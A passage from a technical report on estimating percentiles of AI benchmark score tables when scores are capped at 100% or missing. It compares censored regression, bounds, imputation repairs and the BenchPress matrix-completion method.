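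An index that averages several benchmarks has the same weakness. A model that scores 100% on a saturated test and 40% on a hard one averages 70%, which may be in the middle of the table. If the first score is capped, that average is a lower limit. Percentiles of the index are reliable only below the lowest average that includes a capped score. An analyst can find this cutoff by marking capped scores before averaging, and it may be much lower than the share of capped scores suggests.

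### Regression lines for percentiles

Often the question is how a percentile changes with something else, for instance how the median score on a new benchmark rises with the score on an old one. Powell's estimator answers it without assuming a shape for the errors. He noticed that the median of a capped variable is simply the capped median. If the median of $X$ for models with old score $x$ is $a + bx$, then the median of the recorded scores is $\min(c,\ a+bx)$, whatever the error distribution looks like. The mean of the recorded scores does depend on that distribution. His 1984 paper treats a floor at zero and medians only, but the method extends to ceilings and to other percentiles. One chooses $a$ and $b$ to minimise

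$$\sum_i \rho_\tau\big(y_i - \min(c,\ a + bx_i)\big),$$

where $\rho_\tau$ is the same pinball loss that Zhang and colleagues use for their 98th percentile. *Quantile Regression under Limited Dependent Variable* (2021) gives a form with both a floor and a ceiling, which suits a percentage scale.

If three groups of models have old scores of 60, 70 and 80, and their median values of $X$ on the new test are 80, 95 and 110, a cap of 100 makes the recorded medians 80, 95 and 100. An ordinary straight line fitted to the recorded medians has a slope of 1. Powell's method gives the true slope of 1.5, because a line through 80, 95 and 110, cut off at 100, fits all three recorded medians exactly.

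The third group adds nothing to the estimate of the slope, since any line that reaches 100 or more at that point fits it equally well. The median of 110 for that group is therefore an extrapolation. Powell's method drops the assumption about the shape of the errors but still assumes a straight line, and the relationship between two benchmarks is least likely to be straight near a ceiling.

The method also needs enough cases whose fitted value is below the ceiling. Fitting a median requires groups in which fewer than half of the models are capped, and fitting a 90th percentile requires groups in which fewer than 10% are. A line for the upper percentiles is therefore estimated only from the weaker models.

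Chay and Powell (2001), in *Semiparametric Censored Regression Models*, review estimators of this family and apply them to capped tax records from the 1960s. They find that the earnings of black and white Americans converged significantly. The method works poorly on small samples, and score tables, unlike tax records, are small.

Powell (1986), in *Two-Step Quantile Estimation of the Censored Regression Model*, gives an example with four data points, a floor at zero and a true slope of 1. Each error is equally likely to be +½ or −½. The two points with negative predictors are always at the floor, so there are four possible datasets, depending on the errors of the other two points. In three of them, the fitted line passes through both points above the floor, with slopes of 2, 1 and 1. In the fourth, those two points have the same height. A flat line through them would predict positive values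 for the two points at the floor, so the fitted slope is ½ instead. The average slope is 1.125, above the true value of 1. Powell designed a two-step procedure to remove this bias, but in his simulations it was biased in the opposite direction.

He also summarises earlier simulations in which tobit often did well even when its assumptions were violated. Its bias could be small relative to its advantage in precision unless the sample was fairly large or the errors were very far from normal. This supports using tobit for a table of 30 models, but less strongly when the uncapped scores are as skewed as those in the ARC-AGI-1 column.

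Computation is also difficult because the sum to be minimised can have several local minima. Koenker reports that searching for the lowest one sometimes gives estimates very far from the true values. A less thorough search that starts from the ordinary fit, which ignores the ceiling, often does better.

Powell's method requires the ceiling for every model, including those that didn't reach it. Ceilings can differ between models if testers corrected the answer key or changed the harness. If the analyst knows only the ceilings that models hit, the Kaplan–Meier method from medical statistics can still estimate percentiles. Suppose five models scored 70, 85, 90, 95 and 98, and the 90 comes from an older version of the test with a ceiling of 90. The estimated share of models above 70 is 4/5, and the share above 85 is 3/5. The capped 90 leaves this share unchanged. One of the two remaining models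 scored 95, so the share above 95 is 3/5 × 1/2, or 30%. The estimated median is therefore 95, whereas treating the 90 as an ordinary score would make it 90.

This works only if a model's score ceiling is unrelated to its ability. Koenker says this assumption is often implausible in economics. It is also doubtful for benchmarks if newer, stronger models tend to be tested on the corrected version.

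### Worst-case bounds

An analyst can report every answer that the data allow instead of choosing a tail. Banks, Glinnan and Komarova (2025), in *Bounds on inequality with incomplete data*, do this for the savings of older people in England, some of whom gave a range instead of an exact amount. They measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and approaches 1 if one person has everything. It could be anything from 0.714 to 0.792. These bounds are sharp, meaning that distributions consistent with the answers can produce every value in this range and no value outside it.

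The estimates from several standard imputation methods were all inside the bounds, but they clustered in a range about a third as wide, and their confidence intervals fell far short of covering the rest. Banks and colleagues conclude that the apparent precision came from the imputation rule, not the data. More respondents would shrink the confidence intervals further but would not reduce the ambiguity about where each person's value lies within its range.

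Their method needs a finite upper limit for every range, so the analyst has to supply one for the capped scores. Suppose that in the example with mean 92, no model would score above 120 if the scale continued. The mean of $X$ must then be between 91.3 (all capped models at exactly 100) and 94.5 (all of them at 120). The 95th percentile is between 100 and 120, and the median is exactly 92.0. Normal imputation of the capped scores gave a mean of 89.7, a 95th percentile of 98.8 and a median of 90.3. All three are outside the bounds, so the analyst could have rejected them without knowing the true distribution.

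Scores that are missing instead of capped must still lie between 0% and 100% on a percentage scale, and these limits bound the mean more tightly than the median. Half of the 38 cells in the ARC-AGI-3 column are empty. The mean would be 20.1% if all the missing scores were 0%, and 70.1% if they were all 100%. The median could be anything from about 5% or less up to 100%. The bounds become useful when fewer scores are missing. If a fifth are missing for unknown reasons, the median of the full column lies between the 37.5th and 62.5th percentiles of the observed scores, because the missing scores could all be below it or all above it.

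Bounds can also reveal when a model that fits well gives an absurd answer. *Statistical methods for handling nondetected results in food chemical monitoring data* covers food contaminants, which instruments cannot measure below a detection limit. This limit is a floor rather than a ceiling, but the same logic applies. Among foods with 30% to 50% of measurements below the limit, three methods gave a mean for tomatoes of 4.95 to 4.98 micrograms per kilogram, while a lognormal curve, the best-fitting distribution, gave 23.31. For pears, the three methods gave about 25 and the lognormal curve about 274.

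One of the three methods counts every undetected amount as half the detection limit. Counting it as the full limit would at most double the mean, since the detected amounts stay the same. The mean of the tomato samples therefore cannot exceed 10. A mean of 23 can only come from very high concentrations that the fitted curve implies but the laboratory never found. Lognormal and tobit models for capped scores can likewise imply extreme scores beyond the cap, where nobody can observe them.

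The paper also reports that the 95th percentile varied between methods even for foods with fewer than 30% undetected, where the means nearly agreed (7.80 to 7.82 for pork). The lower estimates came from a method that fits a line to the ordered measurements, and that line is more likely than substitution to explain the difference, unless the limits varied a lot between samples. The paper suggests instead that filling in half the limit is likely to overestimate the percentile. But values filled in below a single limit cannot move a percentile above it, and the Kaplan–Meier estimates, which assume no particular distribution, were close to those from substitution.

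### How much capping is tolerable

*Applying the exposome concept in birth cohort research*, a review of methods for studying environmental exposures, gives rules of thumb for measurements below a detection limit. If fewer than about 5% of the measurements are below the limit, it accepts filling them in with a single value. If more than about 80% are, it advises dropping the variable or reducing it to "detected" and "not detected". In between, it recommends imputation methods made for censored data.

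*Epidemiologic Evaluation of Measurement Data in the Presence of Detection Limits* also questions the use of fixed values. It reports that drawing one random value per undetected measurement gives estimates with little bias but confidence intervals that are too narrow, particularly when more than about 30% are missing. Multiple imputation is better at avoiding this problem, but it needs many measurements when a large share is below the limit. If the analyst only wants a regression line, tobit regression is enough and doesn't require filling in missing values. With 5 to 15 measurements, even maximum likelihood estimates can be biased.

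These thresholds come from fitting means and regressions to chemical measurements, so they apply only loosely to benchmarks. A percentile can be read directly from the data if it lies below the ceiling. In the ARC-AGI-1 column, 27% of scores are capped, which by these thresholds is far too many to replace with a single fill-in value, but the median is below the ceiling and needs no statistical model. In a column with 80% capped, the median equals the ceiling, and only percentiles up to the 20th still describe differences in ability, all among the weakest models.

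## Repairs to the normal model and how they perform

When a score is capped, the analyst at least knows that the model reached the ceiling. A missing score has to come entirely from the imputation model, and a normal curve will put some of the imputed scores above 100%. In the earlier example, where error rates are exponential with a mean of 10 points and half the scores are missing, almost 8% of the scores in the completed column are above 100%. Statisticians have tested the usual fixes for these impossible scores, mostly on variables that, like error rates, cannot go below zero.

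### Rounding and redrawing

The simplest repair is to round any imputed score above the ceiling down to the ceiling. Another is to discard the score and draw again until an allowed value comes up. Most imputation software offers such options. Both repairs make the column look more realistic and restore some of the missing skewness, because they cut off the upper tail of the bell curve.

They also shift the mean, because the impossible scores no longer offset the draws that are too low. Von Hippel calculated the effect on draws that replace an exponential variable with a mean and variance of 1. If $Z$ is normal with the same mean and variance, rounding negative draws up to zero gives a mean of

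$$E[\max(Z,0)] = \Phi(1) + \varphi(1) = 0.841 + 0.242 = 1.083,$$

which is 8% too high, and a variance that is 25% too low. Redrawing gives a mean of $1 + 0.242/0.841 = 1.288$, which is 29% too high, and a variance that is 37% too low. It does more damage because a redrawn value can land anywhere in the allowed range, whereas a rounded one stays at the edge.

In the benchmark example, where half of the column consists of real scores, the effects are:

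| | True scores | Normal draws | Rounded | Redrawn | Rounded, adjusted curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 90 | 90 | 89.6 | 88.6 | 90 |
| Standard deviation | 10 | 10 | 9.4 | 9.1 | 10 |
| 25th percentile | 86.1 | 84.4 | 84.4 | 83.5 | 84.7 |
| Median | 93.1 | 91.7 | 91.7 | 90.4 | 92.7 |
| 95th percentile | 99.5 | 102.8 | 100 | 99.2 | 100 |

Rounding changes only scores above 100, so it cannot change any percentile below the ceiling. The median's error stays the same, but the 95th percentile improves from 102.8 to 100. Redrawing also corrects the highest scores but makes the median less accurate.

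The last column uses a remedy that von Hippel describes. The analyst picks a different normal curve, whose draws have the right mean and variance *after* rounding. Here that curve has a mean of 92.15 and a standard deviation of 12.9, and 27% of its draws end up at exactly 100. The median also comes within half a point of the true value.

No such adjustment works exactly for redrawing, because the far tail of a normal curve falls off almost like an exponential but matches it exactly only infinitely far out. The closest curve that von Hippel gives would, in benchmark terms, be centred on a score of 163 with a standard deviation of 30, and the analyst would keep only the 2% of draws below 100. The shape of those draws matches the exponential well, but the mean error rate of the imputed models is still 10% too high.

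Either repair needs the right limit. Rounding imputed ARC-AGI-1 scores to 100% would still leave them above the apparent ceiling of 98.5%.

### Truncated regression

Truncated regression assumes that scores follow a normal curve around a regression line, with everything above the ceiling cut off. The software estimates the line and the spread under this assumption, then draws the missing scores from the same cut-off curves. This should avoid the shift that simple redrawing causes, because the estimates already allow for the cut.

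The method fails when the data do not follow a truncated normal distribution. For an exponential variable, the best-fitting normal curve is infinitely far away, so the estimates can diverge towards infinity. In von Hippel's two-variable simulation, the average bias in the mean was more than 400,000% because the method occasionally imputed enormous outliers. In one dataset, no observed value reached 11, but some imputed values were 200 or more. In about 1% of the datasets, the software could not find estimates until he loosened the limit.

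The method worked well when the skewness was 1.4 or less, with average biases of at most 3% in the mean and standard deviation. The published ARC-AGI-1 scores have a skewness of about −3.3, which is more extreme than any in the simulation.

### Transformation

Another repair is to change the scale rather than the draws. The analyst transforms the error rates so that they look more normal, imputes on the new scale and converts the values back. This is the ideal method for a single column if the transformed values really are normal.

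Taking logs is a popular choice, but it works badly for exponential error rates. Logs of error rates close to zero are large negative numbers, so the logs have a long left tail. Fitting a normal curve to them and converting back gives imputed error rates with a mean of 12.8 points instead of 10 and a standard deviation of 26. No imputed score is above 100%, but about one in 80 is below 0%, which is also impossible.

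Root transformations do better. If $T$ is the square root of the error rate, the mean of $T^2$ is the square of $T$'s mean plus $T$'s variance. The analyst matches both the mean and variance of $T$, so the imputed error rates have the right mean whatever the shape of the distribution. For an exponential distribution, though, their variance is 23% too low. A fourth root brings that distribution about as close to normal as any transformation can, and von Hippel found a bias of less than 1% in the mean and 13.5% in the variance. In the benchmark example, scores imputed this way would have a median of 93.3 and a 95th percentile of 99.4, compared with true values of 93.1 and 99.5.

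A well-chosen transformation can nearly solve the percentile problem for a single column, but a single column rarely needs imputing on its own. With a second variable, the transformation also bends the relationship between the two. If $Y$ rises in a straight line with the error rate, its relationship with the fourth root of the error rate is curved. Transforming $Y$ as well straightens the relationship somewhat, though not completely.

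### The methods compared

Von Hippel ran all these methods on his two-variable tables, where $X$ is the skewed variable with missing values. He also tried quadratic regression, which adds a squared term so that the line can curve. These are the average relative biases:

| Method | Mean of $X$ | Standard deviation of $X$ | Skewness of $X$ | Slope of $Y$ on $X$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | −6% | −3% | −52% | +1% |
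| Rounded | −1% | −8% | −37% | +5% |
| Redrawn | +2% | −9% | −38% | +4% |
| Quadratic regression | 0% | +6% | −31% | −11% |
| Truncated regression | +404,936% | +417,393% | −29% | −8% |
| Fourth root of $X$ | +5% | +27% | +21% | −17% |
| Fourth roots of both | −5% | −1% | −5% | −20% |

Rounding appears to improve the mean, but this is partly luck. The unmodified mean was too low on average, and rounding pushes it up. When values were missing completely at random, the unmodified mean had no bias, rounding added 3% and redrawing 8%. (The software could not always finish redrawing. In about 8% of the datasets von Hippel had to allow some negative values, so full redrawing would have shifted the mean more.)

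Transforming both variables was the only method that nearly preserved the skewness, but it also biased the slope the most. With a third variable $Z$ that depended on $X$ and $Y$, the same method underestimated the slope for $X$ by 31% and overestimated the slope for $Y$ by 22%, and the skewness was again only 5% off. The transformation places the imputed points in the long tail below the true line, and points far out in the tail influence a slope the most.

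The averages hide a difference that matters for dropped benchmarks, whose missing error rates are mainly near the peak. For that pattern, the results look quite different:

| Missing mainly near the peak | Mean of $X$ | Standard deviation of $X$ | Skewness of $X$ | Slope of $Y$ on $X$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | −10% | +15% | −54% | −9% |
| Rounded | 0% | +4% | −27% | −3% |
| Fourth root of $X$ | +2% | +3% | −1% | −3% |
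| Fourth roots of both | +3% | +18% | −1% | −10% |

Transforming $X$ alone did well on all four summaries. But when the values were missing mainly in the tail, it overestimated the standard deviation by 60% and the skewness by 42%, and underestimated the slope by 31%.

Von Hippel warns against picking a method to suit the circumstances, because the gain from guessing right is small and the loss from guessing wrong is large. Still, he reports that his advice to two researchers to transform a variable before imputing it probably helped. They were studying the percentage of women among parliamentary candidates and among legislators in 171 countries. The figure for candidates was missing for 99 countries, mostly near the peak. Their data give a slope of 0.60 with the transformation and 0.55 without it. He later concluded that the advice had been misguided in general but that 0.60 was probably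 closer to the truth.

When developers have dropped a benchmark, an analyst can often tell from other benchmarks that the strong models are missing scores, so the guess about the pattern is an informed one. But in the simulation, the observed values thinned out gradually towards the peak. If every leading developer has dropped the benchmark, the transformed regression has to extrapolate just as the untransformed one does.

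### A test on questionnaire scores

In *Comparison of methods for imputing limited-range variables*, Rodwell, Lee and colleagues (2014) tested several repairs on real scores with both a floor and a ceiling. The scores came from a 12-question mental health questionnaire that 714 young Australian women had completed. The researchers deleted a third of the scores, imputed them, and repeated this 1,000 times for each of three ways of scoring the answers.

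Under the most skewed scoring, each answer counts as 0 or 1, many women have a total of 0, and the mean is 1.81. Turned upside down, this resembles a 12-question benchmark on which the average model makes 1.81 mistakes. About 23% of the normal draws were below zero. With scores missing completely at random, the results for the mean were:

| Method | Mean, original scale | Coverage | Mean, log scale | Coverage |
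|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted normal draws | 1.81 | 95.0% | 263.63 | 99.2% |
| Rounding | 1.93 | 43.6% | 1.80 | 99.2% |
| Truncated regression | 2.30 | 29.3% | 2.27 | 0.0% |
| Predictive mean matching | 1.78 | 89.4% | 1.81 | 94.0% |

Coverage is the share of 95% intervals that contained the mean of the complete data. Rounding did badly because it raised the mean and made the intervals too narrow. The log-scale mean of 263.63, on a questionnaire whose highest score is 12, came from a few huge values produced when the software converted the draws back. Rounding removed those values, but the log-scale intervals remained too wide.

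Under the least skewed scoring, only 2% of the draws were out of range, and on the original scale all four methods gave a mean within about 0.05 of the correct value, 10.23. The harm from a repair therefore depends largely on how many values need repairing.

Rodwell and colleagues recommend imputing on the original scale and leaving impossible values as they are. Their evidence covers a mean and a regression coefficient, for which all the methods gave similar results, but not percentiles. With a third of the scores missing and 23% of the imputed values below zero, almost 8% of the values in the completed data are negative, so the lowest percentiles would be impossible scores.

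### Borrowing an observed score

Predictive mean matching, the last method in that table, fills each gap with another model's observed score. *Predictive mean matching*, a section of van Buuren's textbook, describes the steps. The software fits a regression and predicts a score for every model. For a model with a missing score, it finds the models with observed scores, typically 3, 5 or 10, whose predictions are closest to that model's prediction. It then picks one of these donors at random and copies its score.

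The regression is used only to find the donors, so its normality assumption matters less. An imputed score can never exceed the highest observed one. In a long column with scores missing completely at random, the donors' scores have roughly the right distribution, so the percentiles should be about right. The method is the default for continuous variables in mice, a widely used imputation package.

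Predictive mean matching needs donors that resemble the models with missing scores. *Imputing With Predictive Mean Matching Can Be Severely Biased* (von Hippel, 2025) describes a case without similar donors. In Mississippi, third-grade pupils who fail a reading test take a second one. About 84% pass the first time, so only the weakest 16% have a retest score. The retest scores are missing at random, because the first score determines who takes the retest.

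He simulated 200 pupils with normally distributed scores and a correlation of 0.8 between the two tests. Matching gave every strong pupil the retest score of one of the five best pupils who had failed, so the imputed scores formed five horizontal stripes on a scatterplot. The mean retest score was 1.1 standard deviations too low, the standard deviation was half the correct value, and the slope was 0.1 instead of 0.8. Ordinary normal regression recovered the slope because it could extend the line beyond the observed scores.

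In 500 simulated datasets per condition, the slope was 84% to 86% too low, whether there were 200 pupils or 1,000 and whether the correlation was 0.8 or 0.4. This is roughly the expected error, because the 16% of pupils with observed retest scores follow the true slope and the 84% with imputed scores follow a slope of zero. If the true slope is 0.8, the overall slope is about $0.16 \times 0.8 = 0.13$. A larger sample doesn't reduce the error because it adds more weak pupils with retest scores but no strong ones.

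When scores were missing completely at random, predictive mean matching biased the slope by about −15% with 200 pupils and by −2% to −3% with 1,000. The 95% intervals contained the true slope only 50% to 70% of the time. Von Hippel concedes that the comparison favours normal regression, which is the correct model for these data. But predictive mean matching also performed badly in absolute terms, and he sees no guarantee that it improves percentiles or skewness when the normal model fits poorly.

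A dropped benchmark resembles the Mississippi retest, except that the ceiling limits the error. GPT-5.6 has no MMLU score, and its donors would be weaker models such as Sarvam-105B, which scored 90.6%. That is probably too low for GPT-5.6, but by at most 9.4 points, because scores cannot exceed 100%. The true relationship between two benchmarks also flattens near a ceiling, so horizontal stripes are less wrong there than in von Hippel's example. On a benchmark that is far from saturated, the ceiling does not limit the error in this way.

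Small tables are a further problem because they may contain few suitable donors or none, as *Multiple Imputation by Predictive Mean Matching When Sample Size Is Small* notes. In the ARC-AGI-3 column, five donors would be more than a quarter of the nineteen observed scores. Kleinke and colleagues summarise earlier simulations in which predictive mean matching generally worked well unless the data were highly skewed or more than about 20% to 30% of the values were missing. The ARC-AGI-3 column is above that range, with half of its scores missing.

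### Models that fit the shape

The methods so far start from a normal regression and correct its output. Other methods let the data determine more of the distribution.

Normal regression has two faults near a ceiling: it fits a straight line and assumes a constant spread. Generalised additive models for location, scale and shape (GAMLSS) replace the line with a smooth curve and fit a second curve for the spread. They can also fit curves for skewness and tail heaviness. To impute missing values, the software fits the curves, generates artificial data from them, refits the curves to that data and draws the missing values from the refitted model. The refitting makes the imputed values reflect the uncertainty about the curves.

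De Jong, van Buuren and Spiess (2014), in *Multiple Imputation of Predictor Variables Using Generalized Additive Models*, deleted 40% of a variable $X$, mostly where $Y$ was high, and checked how often 95% intervals for the slope of $Y$ on $X$ contained the true value. With 1,000 rows and an $R^2$ of 0.75, the coverage was:

| Distribution of $X$ | Normal regression | Predictive mean matching | GAMLSS with normal draws | GAMLSS with beta draws |
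|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 94.4% | 91.5% | 94.4% | – |
| Skewed normal | 45.5% | 88.9% | 94.6% | – |
| Uniform | 93.3% | 92.0% | 94.8% | 94.1% |
| Squared uniform | 17.4% | 90.5% | 94.8% | 86.0% |
| Heavy-tailed | 81.2% | 79.7% | 92.3% | – |

The squared uniform variable is the most like a benchmark column because, like error rates, its values lie between 0 and 1 and cluster at one end. Normal regression overestimated its slope by 7%, which was enough in a sample this large to make most intervals miss the true slope.

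The beta distribution also lies between 0 and 1, so it can never produce an impossible value, and the version in this test has extra parameters for its shape. It worked for the uniform variable but did worse than normal draws for the squared one. De Jong and colleagues therefore recommend normal draws without rounding, even when some of the values are unrealistic. For the slope, getting the curve and the spread right mattered more than staying within the limits. The study did not measure percentiles, which limits this advice in the same way as Rodwell and colleagues'.

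GAMLSS reached 92.3% on heavy-tailed data largely through inflated standard errors, so the result is less good than it looks. The method also needs more data than a linear regression. De Jong and colleagues used at least 200 rows and caution against small samples, which rules it out for many score tables.

Quantile-based imputation assumes no distribution for the scores. For each missing score, the software draws a random number between 0 and 1, say 0.93. It then uses the pinball loss to fit a line with 93% of the observed models below it, and takes the line's height for the model with the missing score as the imputed value. Because every percentile is equally likely to be drawn, the imputed scores take on the shape of the data.

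Kleinke and colleagues found an advantage for this method in a simulation that is also the most direct test of the repairs on percentiles. They took survey data on how often fathers physically punish their children, which are skewed and unevenly spread, and deleted 25% or 40% of the values. They then estimated how the 20th to the 80th percentiles depend on risk factors such as social status. Normal imputation and predictive mean matching had little bias between the 40th and 60th percentiles but more towards either end. GAMLSS and quantile-based imputation were largely unbiased throughout. All four methods had acceptable coverage, because wide intervals made up for the biased estimates, so coverage alone would not have shown which methods were better. The test stops at the 80th percentile, whereas some AI evaluations report the 95th or 98th.

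A fitted percentile line can still rise above 100%. Bottai's slides on quantile imputation suggest first applying a logit or another increasing transformation. The imputed values then convert back to scores within the limits, and percentiles, unlike means, can be converted back directly. *Multiple Imputation for Bounded Variables* (Geraci and McLain, 2018) builds a method on this idea, using a flexible family of transformations. In the paper's simulations, the method handled skewness, two peaks and uneven spread, and outperformed predictive mean matching and normal imputation of logarithms. The paper also applies the method to children's mathematics scores, which are bounded much like benchmark scores.

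If there are too few scores for such methods, a simple bounded distribution may be enough. *Reference-based multiple imputation for longitudinal bounded discrete outcomes* (2026) uses the Kumaraswamy distribution, adapted to whole-number scores that pile up near one end. In its continuous form, the share of scores at or below $s$, as a fraction of the maximum, is

$$F(s) = 1 - (1 - s^a)^b.$$

This curve is easy to draw from because one can solve this equation for $s$. In the benchmark example, $b = 1$ and $a = 9$ give the right mean of 90%. If the analyst fills half the column with draws from the curve, the completed column has a median of 92.8, compared with a true value of 93.1, and a 95th percentile of 99.5, which matches the true value. This example is favourable because the curve closely resembles exponential error rates. With two clusters of scores, as in the ARC-AGI-3 column, the curve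 would need different parameters and might still fit poorly.

The 2026 paper also addresses scores that are not missing at random. In a clinical trial, its method lets analysts assume that patients who dropped out of one group went on like those in a reference group. A benchmark analyst could similarly ask what would follow if withheld scores resembled those of another set of models. The result would be a scenario, because the table cannot be used to check the assumption.

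### Shape against slope

In von Hippel's comparison, the method with the least bias in skewness had the most bias in the slope, while unmodified normal imputation had the most bias in skewness and the least in the slope. This happens because a slope depends on how $X$ and $Y$ vary together, while skewness and percentiles depend only on the distribution of $X$. A transformation can therefore restore the shape of that distribution and still distort how $X$ varies with $Y$.

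An analyst should decide which summary to report before choosing a repair. For a mean or a roughly linear regression, leaving impossible imputed scores unchanged is usually safest. If only the very top percentiles matter, rounding those scores to the ceiling removes most of the visible error and adds only a small error to the mean. Estimating a median or 25th percentile requires a model that matches the shape of the score distribution, and flexible models need a few hundred scores to fit that shape.

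An analyst can impute the same column separately for different summaries, for example using one method for a regression slope and another for a 90th percentile. Passing on a single completed table without saying how its gaps were filled is risky, because the next user may calculate the summary that the method distorts most.

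## Filling in tables of AI benchmark scores

People working with incomplete tables of AI scores seldom use plain normal imputation. One well-documented method, BenchPress, predicts a single score for each empty cell from the pattern of the filled ones. The Epoch Capabilities Index leaves those cells empty and estimates one ability per AI model from the existing scores. Both use an S-shaped scale, which keeps predicted scores below 100%, whereas a normal curve can exceed it. Neither was designed to estimate a column's percentiles accurately.

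### How BenchPress completes a table

Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, asked whether developers could skip some of the dozens of benchmarks they run on each model. The public scores they collected for 188 models on 316 benchmarks filled 7.6% of the table's cells. After merging near-duplicates, they kept models with at least 15 scores and benchmarks with at least eight. This left 84 models and 133 benchmarks, with 2,604 scores filling 23.3% of the smaller table.

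Missing scores in a table this sparse can still be predicted because benchmarks overlap heavily. Zeng and Papailiopoulos found that two numbers per model predict hidden scores better than one or three. The first number roughly represents general ability, and models with more of it do better on all 133 benchmarks. The second separates models that are relatively better at coding and long documents from those that are relatively better at web search and competition mathematics. Two factors also explain more than 90% of the variance in blocks of the table without gaps, but this is weaker evidence because the blocks are small. The block with ten benchmarks has only seven models.

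BenchPress first replaces each percentage score $s$ with its logit, $\ln\big(s/(100-s)\big)$. A score of 50% becomes 0, 90% becomes 2.2 and 99% becomes 4.6, so differences near the ceiling count for more. (A few benchmarks, such as chess-style ratings, have no percentage scale and skip this step.) It then standardises each column by subtracting the mean of the observed values and dividing by their standard deviation. On this scale, its prediction for model $m$ on benchmark $b$ is

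$$\hat{x}_{mb} = a_m + u_{m1}v_{b1} + u_{m2}v_{b2}.$$

Here $a_m$ is the model's average standardised score, $u_{m1}$ and $u_{m2}$ are two numbers that describe the model, and $v_{b1}$ and $v_{b2}$ describe how scores on the benchmark depend on them. The published formula also has an overall level and an offset for each benchmark, but standardising the columns makes both zero.

The software chooses the $u$ and $v$ values that minimise the squared errors on the filled cells, plus 0.1 times the sum of the squares of all the $u$ and $v$ values. This penalty discourages extreme values where there are few data. With the $u$ values fixed, finding the $v$ values is a simple regression, and vice versa, so the software alternates between the two. It averages the results from ten random starting points.

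Finally, BenchPress reverses the standardisation and the logit and clips the result to the range from 0 to 100. Suppose a model averages 0.8 standard deviations above the other models and the two-factor correction for some benchmark is −0.2. If the logits for that benchmark have a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1, the predicted logit is $2 + (0.8 - 0.2) \times 1 = 2.6$, which converts back to 93.1%.

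To test the method, Zeng and Papailiopoulos repeatedly hid half of each model's known scores and predicted them from everything else. The median absolute error was 4.6 points, compared with 10 to 11 points when each gap was filled with the column's average. They tried 84 combinations of scale and prediction method, and several were about as good. For example, keeping the ordinary percentage scale raised the median percentage error only from 7.8% to about 8.3%. The language model GPT-5.5 had a median absolute error of 4.7 points when given five similar models' scores without any names. With the names included, its error fell to 3.5 points, possibly because it had memorized some of the published results.

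BenchPress also preserves most rankings. The completed table correctly orders 92.1% of model pairs whose true scores on a benchmark differ by at least five points, and 83.8% when closer pairs are included. On an updated table from August 2026, with 129 models and 253 benchmarks, the median error was 4.4 points.

### From cell errors to percentiles

These results support using BenchPress to estimate a model's approximate score on a test that nobody has run on it. They are much weaker evidence that the percentiles of a column filled in with these estimates are accurate.

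The test hid only scores that somebody had published. The scores that are actually missing can differ from these, as Zeng and Papailiopoulos acknowledge when they note that their table over-represents popular models on popular benchmarks. The test therefore cannot measure the error that arises when developers withhold disappointing results.

Dropped benchmarks are a problem because the formula measures each model against others that took the same tests. Suppose only older models have taken an old test, averaging 80%, and only strong recent models have taken a set of new ones. A recent model that is average among its peers on the new tests has $a_m = 0$, so before the correction, BenchPress would predict 80% for it on the old test, the same as for an average older model. The two-factor correction has to account for the whole difference between the generations. BenchPress can learn this difference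 only from models that took both kinds of test, and the penalty shrinks the correction. Zeng and Papailiopoulos found that the method predicted the newest third of their models less accurately when they trained it only on the oldest third than when they trained it on the middle third.

They also ran a test closer to real use, predicting the scores of each of 27 models from earlier releases and a few of the model's own scores. The typical median error was 9.2 points with one known score per model, 4.8 with five and 2.6 with ten. But these medians count the known scores as predictions with zero error. Grok 3 Beta has 21 scores in the table, so when ten are known, its median error is the smallest of the eleven real errors, reported as 0.5 points. Claude Sonnet 4.5 has 79 scores, so ten zeros lower its median much less, and its reported median error is 5.7 points.

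A median error also doesn't show how large the worst misses are. Ten errors of 1, 2, 3, 4, 4.5, 4.7, 6, 9, 20 and 40 points have a median of 4.6 and a mean of 9.4, and replacing the 40 with 80 would leave the median unchanged. Zeng and Papailiopoulos report medians because their errors have a long tail. The median is reasonable for describing typical accuracy, but one large miss near the top of a short column can determine that column's 95th percentile.

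In the ranking results, the top of a column was harder to recover than its general order. For the typical benchmark, the completed table correctly identified 72.4% of the models in the top 10% and 83.9% of those in the top 30%. These figures are only indirect evidence about the accuracy of a 95th percentile, which can be right even if the wrong models are at the top.

Error measured in points can also mislead. Benchmarks with widely spread scores are harder to predict, so saturated columns tend to look easy to predict. If all the scores in a column lie between 96% and 99%, an error of one point looks small but is a third of the column's range.

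### Why best predictions narrow the spread

Filling each gap with a single best prediction makes the spread too small, as filling it with the column's mean does, by an amount that depends on how well the method predicts. If the errors are uncorrelated with the predictions, the variance of the true scores is the variance of the predictions plus the variance of the errors, and the filled-in cells lack the error variance.

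Suppose the scores are normal with a standard deviation of 1 and the predictions carry 80% of the variance. The predictions have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.8} = 0.894$, so the 95th percentile falls from 1.64 to

$$1.645 \times 0.894 = 1.47$$

standard deviations above the mean. For a benchmark with a mean of 50% and a standard deviation of 10 points, that is 64.7% instead of 66.4%. The 5th percentile rises by the same amount. If only half of the column is filled in and the rest are real scores, the 95th percentile is 1.56, about halfway between the two.

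Even in this example, which has no skewness and no ceiling, the strongest models look worse than they are and the weakest look better. BenchPress's penalty, which pulls the correction towards zero, probably adds to the effect.

Imputing on the logit scale can also bias the mean, which ordinary regression imputation often gets right. Suppose the predicted logit is 3, a score of 95.3%, and the true logit is equally likely to be 2 or 4. Those logits give scores of 88.1% and 98.2%, which average 93.1%. The predicted logit equals the average true logit, but the predicted score is 2.1 percentage points above the average true score. This happens because, near the 100% ceiling, raising the logit by 1 changes the score less than lowering it by 1.

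### Plausible values

Analysts of school tests have dealt with the narrowing problem since the 1980s. In large surveys such as the OECD's PISA, each pupil answers only some of the questions, so the answers give only a rough estimate of that pupil's ability. These surveys are mainly meant to describe countries and groups of pupils, including the share who are very strong or very weak. Analysts therefore work out the range of abilities consistent with each pupil's answers and background, and draw several values from it at random instead of using one best estimate. These draws are called plausible values.

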